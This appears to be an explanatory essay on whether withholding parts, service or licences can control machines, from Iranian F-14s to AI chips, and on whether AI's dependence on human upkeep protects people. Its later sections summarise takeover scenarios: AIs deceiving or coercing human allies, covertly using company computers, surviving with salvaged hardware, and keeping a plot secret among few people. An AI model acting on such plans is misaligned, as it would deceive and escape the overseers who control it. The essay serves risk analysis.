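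The embargo was only one cause of the decline. Fewer than half of the F-14s were operational when the war with Iraq began. The sanctions were then less than a year old, so Iran should still have had plenty of spares. The revolution had also driven out American technicians and led to purges of Iranian pilots. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* blames a lack of qualified maintenance staff rather than a lack of parts.

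Smithsonian magazine also gives much higher figures, with 40 F-14s operational in 1984 and 25 in 1986. The CIA may have counted too few. It relied partly on satellite photographs and assumed that aircraft in covered shelters were not operational, because it saw no activity around them. But Smithsonian draws heavily on former Iranian pilots and says that Iran's air force records had been altered repeatedly, so the magazine's figures are uncertain too.

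Shortages also limited what the F-14s could do even when they could fly. Their most distinctive weapon was the long-range Phoenix missile, and Smithsonian magazine reports that a lack of one consumable, thermal batteries, ended its use in 1986.

Smugglers tried for decades to supply Iran with F-14 parts, so the Pentagon destroyed its own F-14s after retiring the last of them in 2006. One historian estimates that Iran still had about ten operational F-14s when war began in February 2026. Israeli strikes destroyed at least eight F-14s at Isfahan in March, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, though the historian says some of the targets were wooden decoys.

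### Stolen tractors in Ukraine

A remote lock can work much faster than a parts embargo. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. They drove some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away, but a remote lock stopped the harvesters from starting. The dealer could also track them by satellite. This account comes from one unnamed local source quoted by Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

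The thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, but the report does not establish whether they succeeded. The source expected that the thieves could at least sell the harvesters for parts. Experts cited in DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) thought hackers might be able to unlock the machines. Some American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs.

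The lock protected the dealer's property, but the same technology worries farmers who bought their machines legally. According to DW, some critics fear that manufacturers could disable a vehicle for any reason.

### Servicing chip-making machines in China

Since 2019 the Dutch government has banned ASML from sending China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chip makers instead use older ASML machines, exposing some layers of a chip several times to get finer detail. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that these older machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it in China.

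China relies on 343 such machines for advanced chips, according to Chiu (2026) in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*. If each needs servicing twice a year, technicians must service almost two a day. After a complete cut-off, all of them would be overdue within six months. An overdue machine would not necessarily stop immediately, though. It might first become less accurate and spoil more chips, and Chinese technicians might learn to do some of the servicing.

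Chinese companies have adapted to the sales restrictions by stockpiling equipment. The American Enterprise Institute says they had about two years to buy it before the Netherlands tightened its rules in September 2024, and that Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of this type of machine that year. Working around the lack of advanced machines is expensive. The institute cites estimates that one of the Chinese company SMIC's newest processes costs 40–50% more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and that as few as 20% of the chips are usable.

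Late in 2026, the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would ban both sales and servicing of such machines in China. It would give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. If they did not, the US would extend its own controls to their equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

The bill had not become law by late November, when Congress was negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that the Dutch government was lobbying to keep the two separate. Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if Congress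 passed it.

The United States already has some power over servicing. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. Chiu argues that existing US rules could restrict servicing further without a new law. The American Enterprise Institute suggests using American components as leverage, because ASML's machines contain light sources made by the Californian company Cymer. It recommends trying diplomacy first, since China would probably retaliate and the Dutch might see the move as overreach.

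China is also developing its own replacements. Chiu reports that its leading chip makers could receive a Chinese-built machine of the older type by the end of 2026, although the design is not yet ready for mass production. Chiu thinks allied servicing speeds up China's progress, which is a reason to end that servicing soon. But a cut-off would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic machines, even inferior ones. Either way, withholding service will be less effective once those machines work well.

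### How far do F-35 buyers depend on the United States?

Many American allies fly the F-35 stealth fighter, and some worry that Washington could disable it. The Pentagon's F-35 office said in March 2025 that "there is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense (2025). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, also denies that there is one in *About the F-35*. No public evidence shows that a kill switch exists, but outsiders can't inspect the classified software.

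The United States could weaken a foreign F-35 fleet without a kill switch by withholding parts, service or data. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points out that the aircraft's stealth coating requires specialized facilities and that the United States tightly controls individual parts. The F-35 also uses data files to recognize enemy radars and missiles. Defence Security Asia says that most of these files come from a US air base in Florida and that Israel is the only foreign buyer with substantial independence in software. Without new files, an F-35 could still fly, but it would be easier for new air defences to shoot down.

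In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, that is, to bypass the manufacturer's software restrictions. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify this. Even if he is right, altered software would not provide spare parts. According to TechSpot, Tuinman also argued that the United States needs parts from its allies, and that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters without updates. Mutual dependence gives Washington more to lose from a cut-off, though each European supplier would have to be willing to withhold its own parts.

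F-35 parts are already scarce, even for buyers on good terms with Washington. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US government's auditor, the GAO, reports that American F-35s were fit for at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 44% in fiscal 2025. It lists a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors among the problems. A country that lost American support would probably do worse, unless it flew its aircraft much less or had a large stockpile of parts.

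Tight controls on parts sometimes fail. In September 2026 the Pentagon was investigating how a shipment of F-35 parts was diverted, reportedly into Chinese hands, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probing how shipment of F-35 fighter jet parts was diverted*. A few parts may help a rival study the aircraft, but they would not keep a fleet flying.

### AI chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build a similar lever into AI chips. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would work only for as long as it had a valid licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that uses the chip's firmware, its built-in control software:

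1. A regulator issues a licence that states how much work the chip may do, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. The firmware checks the signature with a matching public key.
3. The chip counts its work, for example in ticks of its internal clock.
4. When it has used up its allowance, it halts until the owner loads a new licence.

The main attraction of renewable chip licences is that a regulator could disable a smuggled or stolen chip without finding it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a milder version in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licences as a "pause button" for large AI projects. Governments or an international body could refuse renewals if a project seemed too dangerous, even after the chips were in use.

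The length of the licence involves a trade-off between stopping chips quickly and tolerating accidental failures of the renewal system. Suppose each licence covers 30 days of continuous work and owners renew it when ten days are left. If the regulator stops renewals, each chip runs for another 10 to 30 days. An accidental failure stops no chips if engineers fix it within ten days. If owners renewed with only one day left, the regulator could stop some chips sooner, but a two-day failure would stop them too. Because the licence counts days of work rather than calendar days, an owner could also make it last longer by using the chips less.

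Accidental lock-outs are a realistic risk. In December 2018, an expired digital certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. Millions of AI chips that relied on one licensing authority could fail together in the same way.

Security is difficult because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. An attacker might install older firmware, interfere with the clock or find a flaw in the signature check, then sell the method to other owners. The 2024 proposal suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks to detect tampering. It also proposes using a firmware update to add licensing to chips already sold, but an owner who wanted to avoid control would have a reason not to install it. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip that accepted it.

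Whoever issues the licences could abuse this power. A government might cut off a rival country's hospitals and companies along with its weapons laboratories, or use the threat to win a trade dispute. Nvidia argued against kill switches in August 2025, partly because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, but the concern is reasonable. If several countries had to agree before refusing a licence, abuse would be harder, but an emergency stop would be slower. Buyers who didn't trust the arrangement might switch to chips that don't need licences.

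### Who would be willing to stop the machine?

The ability to withhold power, parts or service gives control over a machine only if whoever has it is prepared to use it. In the dispute over ASML, the company that services the machines is Dutch, but the strongest pressure to stop servicing them comes from Washington.

It is sometimes unclear who decided to restrict a service. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, were losing their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted Ukraine's fast drones. Elon Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits (Marinero, 2026, *The F-35's Software Dependencies*). President Trump denied ordering them, and Ukraine had to negotiate with both SpaceX and the Pentagon (Kauffmann, 2026, *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*).

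People who depend on a machine are also harmed when it stops. WRS Web Solutions' *Backup Power and UPS Systems in Data Centers* lists payments, medical systems and logistics among the services that a power interruption can disrupt. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, leading airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. Deliberately shutting down a widely used AI service could cause similar harm, even if there were good reasons to do it.

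The more people depend on a system, the more evidence of danger they need to justify stopping it. Suppose letting a suspect system run could cause a $10 billion disaster, and stopping it would cost $100 million. On average, stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If so many businesses came to rely on the system that stopping it would cost $2 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%. People who waited for that much evidence might stop the system too late.

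Operators can make stopping less disruptive by keeping another supplier or a manual procedure ready and testing it regularly. They can also stop the most worrying work first. For example, a data centre could stop training a new model while still running an older one that hospitals use. Operators would have to separate the two jobs in advance so that they could stop one without the other.

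## Does AI's dependence on human upkeep protect people, and for how long?

AI systems still rely on people to replace failed servers, balance the grid and run chip factories. An AI that killed everyone would lose this work, which probably makes sudden extinction less likely for now. The need for human work gives much weaker protection against an AI that takes power while people go on working. Forecasters' estimates of how long this dependence will last range from under ten years to fifty or more.

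### Why killing everyone could be self-defeating

In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, points out that the AI could lose too, because it depends on people for power and hardware. Power plants need staff and spare parts. The group estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes skills that engineers learn through apprenticeship. An AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, so it would have a strong reason to keep the people who do this work alive.

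A very capable AI might learn to do the upkeep itself, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure of this without trying, and that even robots with perfect hands would have to learn each skill. Suppose survival without people takes 1,000 vital tasks, and the AI has a 99.9% chance of managing each one. If the chances are independent and any failure is fatal, it has only a 37% chance of managing them all. An AI that estimated this correctly would want to practise first, and people would notice it running power stations and chip factories much more easily than they would notice hidden goals.

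But people might watch this practice and see nothing wrong with it, because companies have their own reasons to automate. An AI that wanted independence might therefore not need a secret programme to get it. Meta's repair robots and SoftBank's cable-free racks are attempts to run AI computers with less human labour. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

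Samuel Butler made this argument in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He predicted that machines would one day rule people as people rule horses and dogs, but he expected them to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He also saw that this protection could end if machines developed "reproductive organs" of their own, and he expected people to help them do so because it was in people's interest.

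Butler's comparison with animals is only partly reassuring, because farmers depend on their sheep and keep them healthy but also decide where the sheep live, which ones breed and when they die.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out everyone, but could plausibly take over the world while still needing people for physical work. She therefore warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before taking precautions.

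Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how this might happen in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AIs with roughly human abilities are working together against people. They could earn money by trading or research, then recruit human allies with pay, promises, lies or threats. The allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make the project hard to spot. The AIs might also use a company's computers for their own purposes while appearing to do its work.

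Karnofsky estimates how many AIs could run at once by dividing the computation needed to train an AI by the computation needed to run a copy. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of computation could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Both figures are guesses about future AI, and a tenfold error in either changes the estimate tenfold.

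AI Impacts replies that an AI which relied on persuasion or coercion would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. This is a good answer if those people know what they are being asked to support, but most of them would not need to know. A power station operator doesn't know what each customer does with the electricity, and will keep supplying a data centre for an ordinary wage.

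Workers who did find out could refuse to continue, and an AI that depended on them could not kill them all without losing the maintenance it needed. But they would have to act together, and cutting off the electricity would also hurt their families and neighbours. Occupying armies have often kept railways and mines running with local workers who opposed the occupation. So dependence gives people some bargaining power, but they could still lose control over their governments and their own lives.

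### Could a few robots keep an AI alive?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI might need far less than the modern economy to keep itself running. He imagines that all humans have died and one AI remains, as clever as von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI, and the robots repair one another and build more robots from scrap. After many years, the copies restart chip production.

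Power would be manageable for a small group of AIs. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts. A 430-watt solar panel might average 75 watts over day and night, so the server would need about 130 panels, plus roughly 140 kilowatt-hours of batteries to last a 14-hour night. A single GPU and its computer would need about a tenth as much of each, and the panels would fit on the roof of one house. One critic who expected an AI to run out of power within weeks conceded that one with its own solar supply could rebuild, though slowly.

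Chips would not run out quickly either. If an AI ran on 1,000 GPUs and 5% failed each month, it would need 600 replacements a year. A million salvaged GPUs would cover more than 1,600 years at that rate, so deterioration in storage would become a problem long before the supply ran out.

Making new chips would be much harder, but Byrnes argues that the process could be simpler than today's, because manufacturers chose their methods to save money. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw very fine circuit patterns and are far easier to build than ASML's best lithography machines, but they are so slow that an AI would need enormous numbers of them. Using them would avoid the need for ASML's machines, but the AI would still have to build them, purify silicon and make the chemicals.

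This scenario depends on robots that can climb onto roofs, rewire panels and repair one another with whatever they find, before their own motors and hands wear out. No robot today can do this reliably. If future robots can, a group of AIs could survive for decades without a full industrial economy, and their dependence on the grid and on chip factories would protect people much less than AI Impacts suggests.

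### An AI that doesn't care, or gets it wrong

An AI without long-term goals might not object to destroying itself along with everyone else. AI Impacts answers that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill people. This is reasonable for an AI that attacks on its own initiative, but it doesn't cover one that obeys a murderous person. AI Impacts also accepts that some people kill both others and themselves, so some risk remains.

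An AI that values its survival might still risk losing human upkeep if it expected people to shut it down. Suppose it has a 5% chance of surviving without people. Taking that chance would be a bad choice if people would otherwise keep it running for decades, but better than waiting if they planned to delete it next week.

The AI could also misjudge its chances. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes an early fictional case, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". Rebelling robots surround the factory that makes them. The people inside have only one thing to bargain with, the secret formula without which the robots will die out, but one of them has already burned it. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they later beg to rediscover the formula. The robots' dependence on people saved almost nobody because the robots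 attacked before they understood it.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk. They discussed when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep multiplying without any human work.

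Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His forecast draws on his reporting about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Six years before the interview, he expected Starship's small pavement robots to be everywhere soon because they already worked well. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon.

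Cotra and Lee disagree partly about a route that doesn't involve ordinary robots. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI much smarter than people could quickly invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, while Lee thinks this could take decades. There is little evidence either way. The rest of their disagreement concerns robots and factories, where much has happened since.

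### Are robots short of minds or bodies?

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their AI isn't good enough. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more capable very quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands.

Recent progress supports Cotra's view, at least for simpler tasks. Earlier language models gave robots general instructions, such as "pick up the rag", and a specialized program worked out the movements. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can itself specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper.

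The robotics company XDOF tested Astra on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, and it succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model could spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The benchmark was the same, so the better model probably accounts for most of the gain.

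Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, according to 徐's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026).

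The same models still fail at ordinary chores. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and the next best model in 43. The body was identical, so the gap must come from the models. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none left any laundry in the washing machine.

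This test can't show whether the laundry failed because of the model or the robot's three-fingered hands. If a person controlling the same robot remotely can load the machine, the hands are good enough. Tesla's Optimus robots passed an informal version of this remote-control test in 2024, when they served drinks at a party. According to Understanding AI (2026), Tesla apparently had people controlling them because the software couldn't do the job.

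Delicate work is more likely to need better hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors (Newman, 2026, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none can withstand heavy use. Speed is a problem too. Williams reports that Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is much too large to run on a computer inside the robot. A repair robot that relied on it would stop working if the network failed.

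### What would repairs cost?

Lee's second concern is upkeep. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth using, even if it could do everything a person can. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries.

The available evidence mostly supports him. Tesla's robot hands lasted only six weeks when Optimus was learning to sort parcels, and each cost more than $6,000, according to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026). The newspaper puts the total cost of replacement parts at nearly $100,000 a year per robot. Replacing both hands every six weeks would alone cost about $104,000, so the newspaper's total is probably based on lighter use. That total is still about what Agility charges for a year's rental of a Digit, including maintenance.

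If a robot needed $100,000 of replacement parts a year, and their price reflected only labour at $25 an hour, making them would take 4,000 hours of human work. A robot that worked 330 hours a month would work 3,960 hours a year. If it worked as fast as a person, all its work would go into replacing its own parts. A fleet of such robots could not support itself, so it would have no labour left to run a chip industry.

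One early hand design lasted six weeks, but designers can make hands more durable by giving up some dexterity. In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (2026), the journalist Dave Lee quotes Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, who calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Rodriguez thinks many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. Timothy Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after someone redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

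Robots have other weak points besides their hands. Understanding AI reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down, so it works only 33–60% of the time. In some of Agility's robots, a circuit board in the leg gradually bent over thousands of steps. Crouching then disconnected a cable, and the robot fell over. When the robot stood up again, the cable reconnected and the leg worked normally. Better AI might have found the cause sooner, but it could not have revealed the weakness before the board had bent.

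### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Workers know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them, and much of this knowledge is not written down.

Cotra answers that companies could train AI on these tasks while the experts are still working, since the demand for chips makes automation profitable. Cotra adds that more general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining workers are there to deal with the unexpected.

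Robots now need fewer examples to learn a task. The company Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026, another company, Generalist, announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Understanding AI reports that Skild AI followed with a model that the company says can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. This supports Cotra's first answer, because an expert who needs to show a robot each task only once can pass on a lot of knowledge in a year.

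Learning without an expert is harder, especially when feedback is slow. A robot can see within seconds that it has dropped a sock, but a chip takes about three months to make, and a fault may come from any of hundreds of steps. An AI could run many experiments in parallel and measure the wafers during production, so it would not have to wait three months for every lesson. Still, a robot's rapid progress in handling socks is weak evidence of how long an AI would take to learn chipmaking.

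TSMC's first factory in Arizona is a more relevant case. The company delayed the opening because it could not find enough skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The factory later produced about the same share of usable chips as similar ones in Taiwan. So a company can move this knowledge overseas in a few years, but TSMC relied on people who already had it.

### How fast could robot production grow?

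Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if companies were doubling their output of good humanoids every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts. But he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the 100 million or billion robots that might be needed, and he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists.

Production is rising. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives a lower count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных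 роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

If the fourth quarter matches the third, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. The year in which total shipments since the start of 2026 would pass 100 million depends heavily on growth after that:

| Growth in yearly shipments | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2042 |
| 100% | 2036 |
| 300% | 2032 |

The middle row fits Cotra's ten-year forecast, and even the slowest row would fall within Lee's 20 years. But growth of 300% a year is much easier from a few thousand robots than from a few million, because the larger number would require far more magnets, gears and batteries. The table also includes robots that have worn out, and it counts a robot that dances at a trade fair the same as one that works in a factory.

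Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are an early sign of that kind. He also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs, but there is less evidence of those. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla has increased its output roughly tenfold in recent months but still struggles to build the robots reliably, partly because of their hands.

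### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and keep people for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts. The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks. She compares physical work with office work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with methods specific to each. Language models then learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because their training covered all of these.

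Language models' success at controlling robots is what we would expect from Cotra's comparison. But 41% is very far from the reliability needed for the last 1% of a job, and the tasks behind that figure take minutes in a prepared workspace. In a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot from the company Galbot needed about five minutes of training for each new product, according to Understanding AI. That is a small burden in a warehouse, but it would be a serious problem for a robot repairing a mine, where it might come across an unfamiliar part every few minutes.

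Lee proposes watching whether companies buy humanoid robots to replace whole workers. If robots improve but businesses keep choosing fixed machines with human helpers, he would see that as a sign that people are still essential. The type of robot would matter less to Cotra, as long as machines of some kind took over more of the work.

### How many people does AI need?

Full self-sufficiency would come late, so Cotra suggests tracking something easier, the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that it now takes tens of millions. She imagines this number falling until millions of robots do most of the work and a few thousand people do the rest, perhaps wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI can direct them. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them all, but thinks it would still need far more than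 thousands of people.

Some arithmetic shows how much automation separates the two views. Suppose that 30 million people are needed today and the AI population stays the same size:

| Share of the work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee's 99% would therefore leave hundreds of thousands of people. Even after that, the number could stay high because the work is spread across many places. If the AI's supplies came from 10,000 sites and each needed one person on duty at all times, that alone would take about 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

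If the number of people needed fell to thousands, they would be much easier to control. Cotra points out that a few coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough for an AI to do without everyone else. A plot would also be easier to keep secret. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot involving ten people stays secret 90% of the time, and one involving 1,000 people stays secret about one time in 23,000.

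Researchers could replace Cotra's guess with a count. She suggests mapping every stage of AI production, starting with how much of the work at TSMC and in power stations still needs people. The count would have to specify a period, because a data centre can run for months without chip makers but only hours or days without a power supply. It would also need a rule about whether to include indirect workers, such as the farmers who feed the chip engineers, because that choice could change the total by millions.

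Operators could also test this dependence directly by keeping people out of a data hall for a month, leaving repairs to robots, and recording how much computing capacity remained and which faults the robots couldn't fix. Operators of mines and chip factories could do the same for a day or a week. Repeating the tests every year would show whether the need for people was shrinking, which a count of robots sold can't do.

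The count of people AI depends on should also separate experts from people who could do the job under instruction. If AI needed 10,000 engineers whose skills nobody else had, those engineers could stop it by refusing to work. But if it needed 10,000 people to carry boxes and turn bolts, following instructions through an earpiece, it could replace anyone who refused with almost any other adult.
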